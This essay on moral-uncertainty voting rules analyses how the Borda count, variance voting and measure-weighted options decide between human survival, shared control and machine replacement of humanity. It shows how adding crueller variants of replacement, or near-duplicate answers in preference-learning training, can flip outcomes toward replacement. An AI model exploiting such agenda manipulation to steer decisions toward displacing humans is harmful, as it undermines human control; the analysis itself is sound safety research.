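Suppose that in the two-view case the view with 55% credence gives the human-led future 100, the shared future 90 and replacement 0. The view with 45% gives them 0, 90 and 100. The calculation for the 55% view goes as follows:

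1. Find the mean of the three values: (100 + 90 + 0) ÷ 3 = 63.3.
2. Subtract it from each value, which leaves 36.7 for H, 26.7 for S and −63.3 for R.
3. Square these differences and average the squares. The result, about 2,022, is the variance.
4. Take the square root, about 45.0, which is the standard deviation.
5. Divide each difference by the standard deviation, which gives 0.82 for H, 0.59 for S and −1.41 for R.

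The 45% view has the same three values in the opposite order, so its normalised scores are the same with H and R swapped.

| Option | 55% view | 45% view | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led future | 0.82 | −1.41 | −0.19 |
| Shared future | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Replacement | −1.41 | 0.82 | −0.41 |

Variance voting picks the shared future, whereas the Borda count picks the human-led future. Under the Borda count, moving from the human-led future to the shared future loses one step on the 55% view and gains one step on the 45% view, so the view with more credence decides the result. Under variance voting, the same move loses 0.22 on the 55% view and gains 2.00 on the 45% view. To win under variance voting, either the human-led future or replacement would need more than 90% credence behind it.

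This protection depends on how good the compromise is. If the shared future scored less than 55 on both views, the human-led future would win. The shared future's scores could also differ between the views. If it scored only 50 on the 45% view, it would still win, with 0.33, but if it scored only 10 on that view, the human-led future would win by 0.08 to 0.06.

How resources are shared therefore affects the result. If people kept 1% of the world's resources and machines could turn the rest into happiness, a total utilitarian might put the shared future at about 99 on a scale from 0 to 100. If people kept half, the figure might be nearer 50. The Borda count gives the shared future the same score either way, as long as the ranking stays the same.

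### What "equal say" means

Variance voting rests on a principle that MacAskill and colleagues call "equal say", which holds that across a wide range of decisions, a theory's influence should depend only on the credence in it. Without some such principle, the choice of units can determine which theory wins. Average utilitarianism, for example, divides total well-being by the number of people. If we match its units to those of total utilitarianism in a world with one inhabitant, the total view wins almost every decision about population in a world of billions, but the average view wins if we match them in a world with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants.

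An older proposal by the philosopher Ted Lockhart gives every theory the same best and worst values. It agrees with variance voting in the two-view case, but it can give too much influence to a theory that sorts options into two groups. Suppose Sophie has 1% credence in an absolutist ban on lying and 99% in a utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony. If Lockhart's rule covers every option she could ever face, it treats lying to a murderer at her door as being as bad as those ten billion lives, so she shouldn't lie to save her family, even if her credence in the ban falls to 0.000001%. Equalising the variance reduces the ban's influence, because a theory that puts nearly all its options at the two extremes has a large variance for its range.

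MacAskill and colleagues also offer two general arguments for using the variance. A theory that gives every option the same value has no influence, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its values are from being uniform. If we plot the values as a point, with one axis for each option, the distance to the nearest uniform point is proportional to the standard deviation, so theories at equal distances have equal variances.

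Their other argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote will be decisive. The equivalent for a theory is how much a tiny increase in our credence in it would improve the decision by its own standards, if we knew nothing about the other theories. Only equal variances make this improvement the same for every theory.

The case for variance looks less conclusive in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the article by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord on which the book's chapter draws. Under different but still reasonable assumptions, the distance argument can support Lockhart's rule, or a rule that equalises the average distance from the median. The voting-power argument can support equalising the average gap between pairs of options. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord tentatively prefer variance because it is the only measure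 that both arguments can support.

### Slight preferences after normalisation

Variance voting counts the relative sizes of the gaps between options within a theory, but not how much is at stake in the whole decision according to that theory. In the mild-against-grave case, the shared future wins with 0.31, against 0.04 for replacement and −0.35 for the human-led future. This result favors human survival, but it doesn't depend on the absolute size of the 1,000-point loss, since dividing all the grave view's values by 1,000 would leave it unchanged. The shared future wins because it is close to a human-led future on the grave view's scale and halfway up the mild view's scale.

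If the mild view valued the shared future at 0.1 instead of 1, replacement would win with 0.14, against −0.05 for the shared future and −0.10 for the human-led future, and humanity would again end to satisfy a 2-point preference.

MacAskill and colleagues can reply that variance voting is only for theories with no common scale, so "slight" and "grave" have no meaning across them. On the grave view, replacement is the worst option and the drop to it is 99 times the drop from H to S, but we can't say that this drop is larger than any gap in the mild view. Someone who feels sure that it is larger believes the two views can be compared, and according to the book, she should maximise expected choiceworthiness.

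The calculation above equalises variance among the options in a single decision, which the literature calls the narrow version. The broad version can count some of the stakes, still without comparing theories. It sets each theory's scale by its typical spread across the decisions a person might face. Suppose the decision about replacement is a tenth as important as a typical decision on the mild view and ten times as important on the grave view. The mild view's scores then shrink to a tenth and the grave view's grow tenfold. The human-led future narrowly beats the shared future, by 3.16 to 3.13, and replacement is far behind at −6.30.

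*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* recommends the broad version, but MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrow one, partly because nobody can survey every conceivable option. The broad version seems better suited to a decision about human extinction, which most theories would count among the most important anyone could face. But it weakens the protection against unlikely theories. If a theory with 1% credence implies that this decision matters a thousand times more than usual, it would have ten times the influence that a theory held with certainty has in a typical decision.

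### When theories share a scale

MacAskill and colleagues argue that some theories do share a scale. Their clearest example is a pair of utilitarian theories that differ only over whether animals count. Human welfare has the same value under both, so more is at stake under the theory that includes animals.

A similar pair of theories could differ only over whether machine minds count. Suppose both value a human-led future at 100, while replacement is worth 0 if only humans count and 10,000 if machines do too. Replacement then has the higher expected choiceworthiness once the credence that machines count exceeds 1%. Counting stakes protected humanity against the mild view, but here humanity survives only if we are nearly certain that machine welfare doesn't matter. Under a Borda count, replacement would win only if the credence that machines count exceeded 50%.

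A theory may settle the relative value of everything it covers and still leave open how much is at stake overall. MacAskill and colleagues describe Thomas, who used to think human welfare was ten times as valuable as animal welfare and now thinks they are equally valuable. He may have concluded that humans matter less than he thought, or that animals matter more. Both conclusions produce the same rankings and the same ratios between differences in value, but more is at stake if he concluded that animals matter more.

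They treat these as two distinct theories and tell the decision-maker to divide her credence between them. Someone who comes to value machine welfare as highly as human welfare faces the same choice. Her choice could determine whether replacement wins, and she may have little besides intuition to base it on.

### Combining rankings and amounts

When a decision-maker's moral theories supply different kinds of information, one natural approach is to combine them in stages, starting with the theories that supply the most. The decision-maker first averages the theories that share a scale, then uses variance voting to combine the result with theories that measure how much better one option is than another but share no common scale. A Borda count then combines that outcome with the theories that only rank options.

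MacAskill and colleagues reject this multi-step procedure because of an example that becomes alarming with the options of the two-view case:

- 4/9 credence in an ordinal rights view: H > S > R
- 2/9 in a welfare view that expects the machines to be miserable: H 20, S 10, R 0
- 3/9 in a welfare view that expects them to be happy: H 0, S 10, R 20

The two welfare views share a scale, so the procedure averages them first and gets H 8, S 10 and R 12. The average enters the Borda count as a single ranking, R > S > H, with 5/9 of the credence, and replacement wins. Yet theories with two-thirds of the credence rank the human-led future first. If the decision-maker gave up the pessimistic welfare view, the rights view would have 4/7 of the credence and the human-led future would win. The procedure violates Updating Consistency because losing credence in the pessimistic view improves the result by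 that view's standards.

They very tentatively prefer a one-step procedure. It gives each ordinal theory its Borda scores, scales those scores to the same variance as the values of the other theories, and averages everything at once. Theories that share a scale keep it, because the procedure scales them as a group. In the example, the human-led future wins with 0.41, against 0 for the shared future and −0.41 for replacement. This is another reason to prefer the Borda count to pairwise majority, which produces no scores to scale and so would require the multi-step procedure.

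To apply the one-step procedure to the four-option case, suppose that only the total welfare view supplies sizes, and that it gives replacement 100, a small reserve 99, the shared future 50 and the human-led future 0. At the original credences, the shared future still wins, with 0.41 to the reserve's 0.25. As credence in the total welfare view rises, the reserve overtakes the shared future at about 43%, compared with 49.6% under the Borda count, and replacement wins only above about 98%, compared with 58.3%.

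Replacement does badly because the total welfare view gains almost nothing by getting rid of the last few people, while the other theories lose a lot. If keeping the reserve meant giving up a lot of welfare, and the total welfare view gave it only 60, replacement would win above about 60%. Counting the sizes of the gaps therefore protects human survival better when survival takes little away from total welfare, but it makes human control easier to lose.

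The procedure also gives more weight to a simple prohibition. Under the usual Borda count, a theory that ranks H, S and P equally and replacement last puts replacement 4 points behind the average of the others. A strict ranking with replacement last produces the same gap. After the scores are scaled to equal variance, the gap is about 2.31 for the prohibition and 1.79 for the strict ranking. A rights view that forbids replacement and permits everything else would therefore have about 29% more influence against replacement than one that also ranks the permitted options.

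However, MacAskill and colleagues report an objection from Tarsney that the one-step procedure can also violate Updating Consistency when the facts are uncertain as well as the morality. Suppose the two welfare views above are really one theory, combined with uncertainty about whether the machines would be happy, and the rights view assigns the values 20, 10 and 0 on its own scale. If the decision-maker averages over the facts before scaling, the single welfare theory favours replacement and has 5/9 of the credence, so replacement wins. Suppose she then rules out the possibility that the welfare theory is true and the machines would be miserable, and spreads its 2/9 of the credence proportionally over the remaining possibilities. The human-led future now wins, even though she has only ruled out a possibility in which replacement was the worst option.

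Their tentative answer is to treat each combination of a moral theory and a set of facts separately and average over all the combinations at once. This removes the anomaly, but it overrides any theory that has its own rule for handling risk. For example, if a theory required extreme caution about irreversible outcomes, this method would count the theory's judgments about outcomes that are sure to happen but ignore its requirement of caution.

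### Agents trained to vote

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tested some of these rules on software agents. They trained the agents by trial and error in simple grid worlds modelled on trolley problems, in which an agent can sacrifice one person to save several. Every action and its immediate outcome had a score under each moral theory, and the designers fixed the credences in advance. Because the agent had to make a series of choices, a theory's vote on an action depended on what would probably happen afterwards, given that the other theories would also influence later choices.

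They compared expected choiceworthiness with two voting systems. Expected choiceworthiness was easy to train, but changing a theory's units changed that theory's influence. In the system they call Nash voting, each theory has an equal budget of votes to spend for or against actions over the whole series of choices, and the agent weights those votes by credence. The theories learn to spend their votes strategically, as competing players would. A theory can therefore save its votes for the choice that matters most by its standards, so the votes can reflect stakes without a common scale.

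Nash voting had two main flaws. Raising the stakes for one theory across the whole series didn't increase its influence, because the theory had already planned to spend its entire budget. The agent also couldn't choose an action that no theory ranked first, however good a compromise it was, because a theory with even a slight preference could put all its votes on its favourite. This second flaw would rule out the shared future in the two-view case. Training was also often unstable, and charging theories the square of their votes, which economists generally favour, made it less stable than charging a fixed amount per vote.

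The other system was variance voting, which calculates each theory's votes from its values, leaving no room for strategic voting. Ecoffet and Lehman scaled each theory by its average variance over the situations the agent could encounter, which is close to the broad version. This addressed the causes of both flaws, but variance voting was more sensitive to irrelevant alternatives, so adding an option could change which existing option won.

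## How near-duplicate options can change the winner

Adding options can also change the winner under the Borda count, even when the new options are slightly worse copies of an existing one and nobody would choose them. In the four-option case, adding three crueller versions of replacement makes replacement win. No theory changes how it ranks the original four options, and the decision-maker's credences stay the same.

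### Independence of clones

In 1987 the economist Nicolaus Tideman proposed a condition that rules this out. A group of candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outside candidate between them. A voting rule is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether an outside candidate wins.

Clones can differ a great deal in other ways. In the four-option case, the human-led future, the shared future and the reserve are clones, because three theories rank all of them above replacement and the total welfare view ranks all of them below it. A rule that is independent of clones would therefore choose between survival and replacement as if there were only one form of survival, and replacement would win once the total welfare view had more than 50% of the credence. Under the Borda count the threshold is 58.3%, because the list has three forms of survival and only one form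 of replacement. Humanity's extra protection between those two figures is therefore a clone effect.

MacAskill and colleagues discuss a less welcome effect, using an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie. A runaway train is heading for five workers. A bystander can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train down a track where it will kill one person, or push a large man in front of it. Her credences are:

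- 40% in utilitarianism: flick > push > do nothing
- 30% in simple Kantianism: do nothing > flick and push, which it ranks level
- 30% in sophisticated Kantianism: do nothing > flick > push

Now suppose the switch can move either left or right, with the same effect. The table gives each option's Borda score, which is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it.

| Option | One way to flick the switch | Two ways |
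|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Flick the switch (each way) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Push the man | −0.90 | −1.60 |

Under ranking-based voting, the bystander should flick the switch if there is only one way to flick it, but should let the five workers die if there are two. Theories with 60% of her credence rank doing nothing above flicking, so each extra way of flicking adds 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 to the score for doing nothing. Flicking left and flicking right tie with each other, so neither gains anything from the comparison between them.

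Tideman's definition is slightly stricter, because it also requires that no voter rank an outside candidate level with a clone. Simple Kantianism fails this condition by ranking pushing level with flicking, but the problem would arise even without that tie. If simple Kantianism ranked flicking above pushing, flicking would start with a bigger lead, and three extra ways of flicking the switch would still be enough to make doing nothing win.

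### Exact duplicates and dominated variants

The two ways of flicking the switch are exact duplicates, because every theory ranks them equally. A dominated variant is a version that every theory ranks immediately below the original. Dominated variants are easy to invent, because adding pointless harm makes almost any plan worse. For example, a version of replacement in which people suffer more before they die, with no benefit to the machines, would be worse on all four theories.

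At the original credences, adding exact duplicates of replacement doesn't help it. The three forms of survival each beat a duplicate by 65% to 35%, so each gains 0.30 points, while replacement ties with its duplicate and gains nothing. One duplicate increases the shared future's lead over replacement from 1.70 to 2.00. At these credences, no number of exact duplicates of any option can stop the shared future from winning.

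The effect reverses once the total welfare view has more than half the credence. At 55%, the reserve beats replacement by 0.46 to 0.30. Each exact duplicate of replacement lowers the reserve's score by 0.10, because the reserve now loses to the duplicate too. With two duplicates, the reserve scores 0.26 and replacement wins. Enough exact duplicates can therefore remove all of the Borda count's extra protection above 50%.

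Dominated variants are more dangerous because they can help an option that theories with most of the credence oppose. Every theory ranks replacement above its crueller versions, so replacement gains one point from each version added. The shared future gains only 0.65, because the total welfare view ranks the crueller versions above it. Each variant therefore narrows the gap by 0.35. Replacement starts 0.85 behind, so three variants are enough to put it ahead.

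The next table uses the simpler form of the score, which counts only the options ranked below, since there are no ties.

| Dominated variants added | Human-led | Shared | Reserve | Replacement | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.44 | 1.90 | 1.61 | 1.05 | Shared future |
| One of the reserve | 1.96 | 2.42 | 2.61 | 1.40 | Protected reserve |
| Two of the human-led future | 3.44 | 3.36 | 2.57 | 1.75 | Human-led future |
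| Two of replacement | 2.74 | 3.20 | 2.91 | 3.05 | Shared future |
| Three of replacement | 3.39 | 3.85 | 3.56 | 4.05 | Replacement |
| Three of replacement, one of the shared future | 3.66 | 4.85 | 4.04 | 4.40 | Shared future |

Someone who controls the list can make any of the four original options win by adding three or fewer variants. Human control is easier to lose than human survival, because adding one slightly worse version of the reserve is enough to put machines in charge.

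The Borda count never picks an option that loses to every rival head-to-head. This guarantee no longer rules out replacement, because replacement beats its own crueller versions, even though it still loses to each form of survival by 65% to 35%.

Low credence in the total welfare view does not fully protect against this either. If that view has only 5% of the credence, and the others share the rest in their original proportions, replacement wins once 44 crueller versions of it are added to the list. At 1%, it wins once 235 are added. The most that a theory with 1% credence can add to an option's score rises with the number of options, from 0.03 with four options to 2.38 with 239.

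The last row of the table shows that adding a near-duplicate can also protect humanity. One slightly worse version of the shared future gives the original a full point and replacement only 0.35, which is enough to make the shared future win again. This helps only if someone thinks to add the variant, but supporters of survival have an advantage if both sides add variants. Each variant of the shared future gains the original 0.65 points on replacement, while each variant of replacement gains replacement only 0.35 points on the shared future.

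### A rule for two opposed views

For two opposed views, a simple formula shows how credence trades off against the number of versions. Suppose there are *m* versions of the human-led future, *s* middle options and *n* versions of replacement, counting the originals. One view has credence *p* and ranks every version of the human-led future above the middle options, and the middle options above every version of replacement. The other view has credence 1 − *p* and ranks the three groups in the opposite order. Both views agree on the ranking within each group.

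On the first view, the best version of replacement is *m* + *s* places below the best version of the human-led future. To get there, one passes the other *m* − 1 versions of the human-led future and the *s* middle options, then takes one more step. On the second view, the best version of replacement is *n* + *s* places above the best version of the human-led future, for the same reason. A Borda count weights these leads by credence, so the human-led future beats replacement when:

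*p* × (*m* + *s*) > (1 − *p*) × (*n* + *s*)

In the two-view case, *p* is 0.55 and there is one option of each kind. The left side is 0.55 × 2 = 1.10 and the right side is 0.45 × 2 = 0.90, so the human-led future wins. Adding one crueller version of replacement raises the right side to 0.45 × 3 = 1.35. Replacement now wins the whole vote with 1.90 points, against 1.65 for the human-led future and 1.55 for the shared future.

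If someone then adds a slightly worse version of the human-led future, the left side rises to 1.65 and the human-led future wins again. The more credible view prevails whenever the two sides have the same number of versions, but even a very credible view can lose when the numbers differ. With one middle option and 99% credence in the first view, replacement overtakes the human-led future once there are 198 versions of replacement.

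More middle options make it harder for replacement to overtake the human-led future. With 20 of them and 55% credence in the first view, replacement requires five crueller versions to do so, instead of one. However, the formula compares only the two extremes, and a middle option may beat both. Adding one slightly worse version of the shared future to the original two-view case makes the shared future win with 2.00 points, against 1.65 for the human-led future and 1.35 for replacement.

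### Whether the added options carry information

After someone adds three crueller versions of replacement, the total welfare view ranks all three below replacement but above the reserve. Maskin reasons that the gap between two options is probably wider when other options fall between them, so this ranking might look like evidence of a strong preference for replacement over the reserve.

Nehring imagines two projects, then adds some "slightly inferior variants" of the less popular one. If the descriptions make it obvious that the variants are slightly worse, perhaps because each wastes a few pennies, anyone could have predicted the new rankings from the old ones. The variants therefore add no information about the original projects, and he sees no argument for changing the choice. The case is less clear if the options are only labels with no known connection between them, because a project's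 better record against the other options might then count slightly in its favour.

Crueller versions of replacement are clearly the same kind of case as the wasted pennies. Maskin's exchangeability assumption also fails here, because everyone knows in advance where the variants will rank. Thinking of worse ways to carry out replacement doesn't make replacement matter more under the total welfare view.

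Nehring also proves that enough variants can overturn any majority. When there are two projects and a share p of voters prefers the less popular one, that project wins once it has at least 1/p − 1 variants. If 5% prefer it, 19 variants are enough.

Nehring's simplest remedy is to give no weight to an option if everyone ranks it below the same other option. This would remove the crueller versions of replacement, but it is easy to get around. Suppose one percentage point of the rights view's credence goes to a slightly different rights view, which ranks the three crueller versions above the original and in reverse order. This second view might hold that a quicker death denies people the chance to resist. No version is now dominated, so the remedy removes none of them, and replacement still beats the shared future by 4.02 to 3.85.

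### How the other rules respond

Neither kind of addition changes the pairwise majority result in the four-option case. The contest between two options depends only on how the theories rank those two, so the shared future still beats replacement by 65% to 35% and beats each crueller version by the same margin. In the trolley case, doing nothing wins by pairwise majority however many ways there are to flick the switch.

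When there is a cycle, the result depends on which pairwise method is used. The Simpson–Kramer method isn't independent of clones. In the earlier case, it picks replacement because the three forms of survival beat one another in a cycle. If only one form of survival were on the list, replacement would lose by 55% to 45%. Nehring notes that clones can't change the method's winner when they all tie with one another. Ranked pairs, which Tideman introduced in the same 1987 paper, passes his test.

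The crueller versions don't affect first-choice voting, because no theory ranks them first. But theories that favour survival split their votes among its different forms, which lets replacement win the four-option case. If replacement's 35% were likewise divided almost equally between two theories that preferred different kinds of machine, the human-led future would win with 27%. A faction should therefore propose as many versions of its favourite as it can under the Borda count, but only one under first-choice voting.

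Near-duplicates don't distort approval voting as long as a theory's approval of an option doesn't depend on which other options are listed. They can distort variance voting, which rescales each theory's values to have the same variance, because even exact duplicates change the spread of those values. MacAskill and colleagues describe two theories that both have a variance of 54 over four options. Splitting one option into two raises the variances to 59.2 and 66.2, so the second theory loses influence relative to the first after rescaling.

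Real options are rarely perfect clones. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) considers candidates that almost all voters rank next to each other, and proves that no rule can be fully independent of them if it follows the majority when there are only two candidates. The problem can arise with two similar reserves, one on an island and one in the mountains:

- 49% credence in a view that ranks mountain reserve > island reserve > replacement
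- 49% in a view that ranks replacement > mountain reserve > island reserve
- 2% in a view that ranks island reserve > replacement > mountain reserve

The mountain reserve beats the island reserve by 98% to 2%. The island reserve beats replacement by 51% to 49%, but replacement beats the mountain reserve by the same margin. If the rule picks replacement, removing the mountain reserve makes the island reserve win. If the rule picks either reserve, removing the island reserve makes replacement win. So whichever option the rule picks, removing one of two nearly identical reserves can change whether humanity survives.

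This is still a much smaller problem than the Borda count has. The example depends on contests as close as 51% to 49%, whereas adding dominated variants can overturn a majority of any size under the Borda count.

### Who could add options

MacAskill and colleagues dismiss worries about strategic voting because a moral theory can't lie about its ranking. This is a good reply to worries about false rankings, but adding crueller versions of replacement changes the result even though every ranking is accurate, so whoever chooses the options can influence the outcome.

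Honest voting makes this problem worse, although Borda is supposed to have answered complaints about tactical voting by saying that his scheme was intended only for honest men. Crooked Timber's *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) imagines an election in which the Blues run two candidates against one Red. With 60 Red voters, 40 Blue voters, and three, two and one points for the three places, the Red candidate gets 220 points. If all the Reds rank the Blues' favourite second, that candidate wins with 240. The Reds can prevent this by dividing their second places equally between the two Blues, which leaves the stronger one with 210. Moral theories' rankings can't be adjusted in this way. A theory that ranks replacement above a crueller version of it has to keep that order, even when this helps replacement win.

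The Reds' defence also fails if the split is 54–46. They then need a second candidate, the Blues respond with a third, and so on. Crooked Timber concludes that a workable election has to restrict who can stand, and that the restriction amounts to a first round of voting. Under moral uncertainty, drawing up the list of options is similarly part of the decision, but the theories don't vote on it.

Dummett (1998), in *The Borda count and agenda manipulation*, discusses the standard objection that someone can help an option by introducing another that every voter ranks immediately below it. He thinks that strategic use of this tactic is "not greatly to be feared", although it reveals a defect in the system. That seems reasonable for elections, where finding candidates takes some effort and opponents can see what is happening. It is less reassuring when a person or a computer program draws up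 a private list, because adding options takes almost no effort and there may be no opponent to add any in response.

Someone who wants replacement to win could exploit this by presenting replacement as many detailed plans, including several that are obviously worse than the best one, and human survival as a single option. They wouldn't need to know the decision-maker's credences or argue for a different moral theory.

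The same imbalance can arise by accident. A designer who has studied replacement closely may list several ways of doing it because she knows those distinctions. A more cautious designer might list many ways of protecting humanity, which would tilt the count in the other direction.

An agent that searches for its own options may produce clusters of similar plans, because many search methods make small changes to plans that already look promising. If the agent uses a Borda count, an early favourite could score higher simply because the search has produced many slightly worse versions of it. The result would depend partly on where the search began and how long it ran, which have nothing to do with how likely each moral theory is to be true.

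Merging near-duplicates before voting would help, but the decision-maker needs a principle for choosing which options to merge. Tideman's definition isn't enough by itself, because it treats the human-led future, the shared future and the reserve as clones, even though humanity would live very differently in each. MacAskill and colleagues instead propose giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its weight.

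### Borda counts in preference learning

A machine-learning system can use something close to a Borda count without its designers intending it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, people say which of two answers they prefer. A program then learns to give answers scores that fit these preferences, and the developers train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores.

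The usual statistical model, named after Bradley and Terry, assumes that an answer is more likely to win a comparison the higher its score is. If *u*(A) and *u*(B) are the scores of two answers, the chance that someone prefers A is:

e^*u*(A) ÷ (e^*u*(A) + e^*u*(B))

This would be appropriate if everyone had the same underlying preferences and made only random errors. But people disagree for reasons that the training data doesn't record. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the learned scores then rank the answers by Borda count. The proof assumes that the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the data is unlimited, and the program can learn any set of scores.

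*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an equation for each answer's average win rate, which is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over its rivals. This rate equals the average win rate the model predicts plus a small multiple of the answer's score in the model. The second term comes from a penalty that keeps the scores from becoming too large. Both terms rise with the score, so an answer with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. The average win rate is also the answer's Borda score divided by its number of rivals, so the model's scores and Borda scores produce the same ranking.

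Suppose developers collected comparisons of the four futures from people whose views matched the four theories in the same proportions. The shared future would have an average win rate of 63.3%, the highest of the four. If the developers then added three crueller versions of replacement, replacement's win rate would be 67.5% and the shared future's 64.2%. The program would learn to score replacement highest, even though 65% of the people had ranked it below every form of human survival.

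Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their theorem in a small simulation. Each option was a number between 0 and 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, while options above 0.8 were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal probability. The average value therefore kept rising as the number increased past 0.8, but options above 0.8 lost about half of their comparisons. The learned scores closely followed the Borda count instead of the average value.

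They also trained models on real comparisons in which people had judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness, so the two goals acted rather like two voters. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, the model trained on helpfulness alone preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for the model trained on harmlessness alone and 25.1% for the model trained on both.

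Unlike moral theories, the people making comparisons can also misreport their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the link to the Borda count gives people a reason to do this, since misreporting can influence the learned scores. A developer who trained a system on people's moral judgements could therefore face both misreported preferences and a badly chosen list of options.

However, not every system trained on comparisons uses a Borda count. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports a result by Xiao and colleagues that the method respects pairwise majorities if a single evaluator labels each comparison. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), many prominent systems reduce the judgements on each pair to a majority verdict before training, so a 65% victory counts the same as a unanimous one. In the four-option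 case, the shared future would win all its contests and stay first, no matter how many crueller versions of replacement someone added.

### Training that resists near-duplicates

Procaccia and colleagues study the effect of nearly identical answers in the training data, such as two that differ only by a synonym. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if adding an answer close enough to an existing one changes the learned scores only very slightly, and they prove that the standard method is not robust in this sense. This requirement is stricter than independence of clones because every score must be stable, not just the winner.

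Procaccia and colleagues' alternative gives each answer a weight that depends on how different it is from the others. It treats all possible answers as points in a space, and an answer's weight is the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In one example, the space is a square with answers at three of its corners, weighted 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy beside one of the answers weighted 0.375 raises the combined weight of the original and the copy to 0.42, while the other two answers drop only slightly, to about 0.34 and 0.24. Procaccia and colleagues prove that training with these weights is robust to approximate clones.

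They also tried both methods on descriptions of Paris written by a language model. The same model simulated people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions about romance originally had the highest average score, but adding near-duplicates put descriptions about art first. Under the weighted method, the scores stayed roughly the same when near-duplicates were added.

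The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but not how common it is. Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary answers about Paris may not fall into such distinct groups, and that the effect depends on the annotators' preferences. Later work gives some reason to expect the problem elsewhere. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* argues that near-duplicates are a natural feature of generated language, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the effect of clones among the failures that training methods can inherit from the Borda count.

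The weighted method also needs a measure of how similar two options are. For text, Procaccia and colleagues use embeddings, which represent the meaning of a passage as a list of numbers. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that most research connecting AI training with voting theory treats the options as unstructured, with no distances between them. It is also unclear which distance would suit moral choices. Two descriptions of a reserve might differ by only one word, "voluntary" or "compulsory", but under a rights view they could be completely different options.

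## Whether giving options a size removes the problem

Listing crueller versions of replacement can help replacement win because the Borda count gives every listed option the same weight, even if it barely differs from the options next to it. In *Interval-Scale Theories and variance voting* (2020), a chapter of *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill and colleagues propose weighting options by size instead. Splitting an option in two then divides its size between the parts, so a more detailed list doesn't automatically change the result.

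### Scoring by size

This kind of size is called a measure. It gives each set of options a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for the whole set and 0 for the empty set. If two sets have no options in common, their combined size is the sum of their separate sizes. Everything the decision-maker could do is like a shape on a page, with each option as an area within it. An option's size is not the probability that she will choose it.

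The Borda score then adds up sizes instead of counting options:

Borda score of A = Σ credence in T × (size of everything T ranks below A − size of everything T ranks above A)

If all the options on a list are the same size, the new score is the old score divided by the number of options, so the winner stays the same.

In the trolley case, having two ways to flick the switch instead of one made the Borda count recommend letting five workers die. Suppose doing nothing, flicking the switch and pushing the man each have a size of 1/3. Flicking scores 0.167, doing nothing 0.133 and pushing −0.30. If the switch can move left or right, each direction has a size of 1/6. Theories with 60% of the credence still rank doing nothing above two-thirds of the space, and utilitarianism, with 40%, still ranks it below two-thirds, so doing nothing still scores (0.60 − 0.40) × 2/3 = 0.133. Each way of flicking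 still scores 0.167, however the 1/3 is divided between them.

The measure also allows for infinitely many options. If the options below A have sizes 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, their total size is 1/2, so A still has a definite score. MacAskill and colleagues use the same method to stop exact duplicates from affecting variance voting.

### Slightly worse versions

The trolley example involves only exact duplicates. Dominated variants, which every theory ranks just below the original option, were the more dangerous additions, and they still cause problems after options are given a size.

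In the two-view case, 55% of the credence is in H > S > R and 45% in R > S > H. If each option has a size of 1/3, dividing replacement into two halves gives each half a size of 1/6.

| Option | R undivided | Two equally good halves | One half slightly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-led future | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Shared future | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacement (best version) | −0.07 | −0.07 | 0.10 |

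In the last column, the view with 55% ranks the better half of replacement above options that make up 1/6 of the space and below options that make up 2/3, a difference of −1/2. The view with 45% ranks it above all the other options, which make up 5/6 of the space. The better half of replacement therefore scores 0.45 × 5/6 − 0.55 × 1/2 = 0.10, so replacement wins.

The two halves of replacement could be almost identical. If people suffer for one extra second in one of them, and every theory counts that as worse, replacement goes from last place to first. This can't happen under variance voting with sizes, because a slightly crueller version has nearly the same value as the original on every theory. Dividing replacement therefore hardly changes the average or the variance.

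### A limit on what variants can do

The repair still helps. Dividing replacement into versions doesn't change the scores of the other options, because the total size of replacement stays the same. The best version's score rises by exactly the combined size of the worse versions, which must be less than the size of replacement as a whole, even if there are infinitely many crueller versions.

In the two-view case, let *p* be the credence in the view that ranks the human-led future first. The human-led future scores (2*p* − 1) × 2/3, and undivided replacement scores the same amount below zero. Variants can add almost 1/3 to replacement's score, so the human-led future is safe from it when:

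(2*p* − 1) × 2/3 ≥ 1/3 − (2*p* − 1) × 2/3

This simplifies to 2*p* − 1 ≥ 1/4, or *p* ≥ 62.5%. Without sizes, enough variants could overturn even 99% credence.

Very small variants don't help replacement much either. At 55% credence in the first view, the crueller versions must make up more than 40% of replacement's size for it to win. But almost every way of carrying out a plan is worse than the best way, so in a detailed description of replacement, the crueller versions could easily exceed that share.

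The limit protects humanity better in the four-option case. If each option has a size of 1/4, undivided replacement scores −0.225, and dividing it can't raise its score above 0.025. The shared future scores 0.20, so at the original credences no number of crueller versions can make replacement win.

Human control is less secure. The protected reserve scores 0.055, but dividing it into versions can raise the best version's score to almost 0.305. Two versions of equal size, one slightly worse than the other, aren't enough to defeat human control, but three are, because the best one then scores 0.22. When options had no sizes, adding a single worse version was enough to put machines in charge.

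Giving options a size also doesn't restore the guarantee that replacement loses when theories with most of the credence rank it last. If the sizes are equal and there are enough crueller versions of replacement, it wins once the total welfare view has about 43% of the credence.

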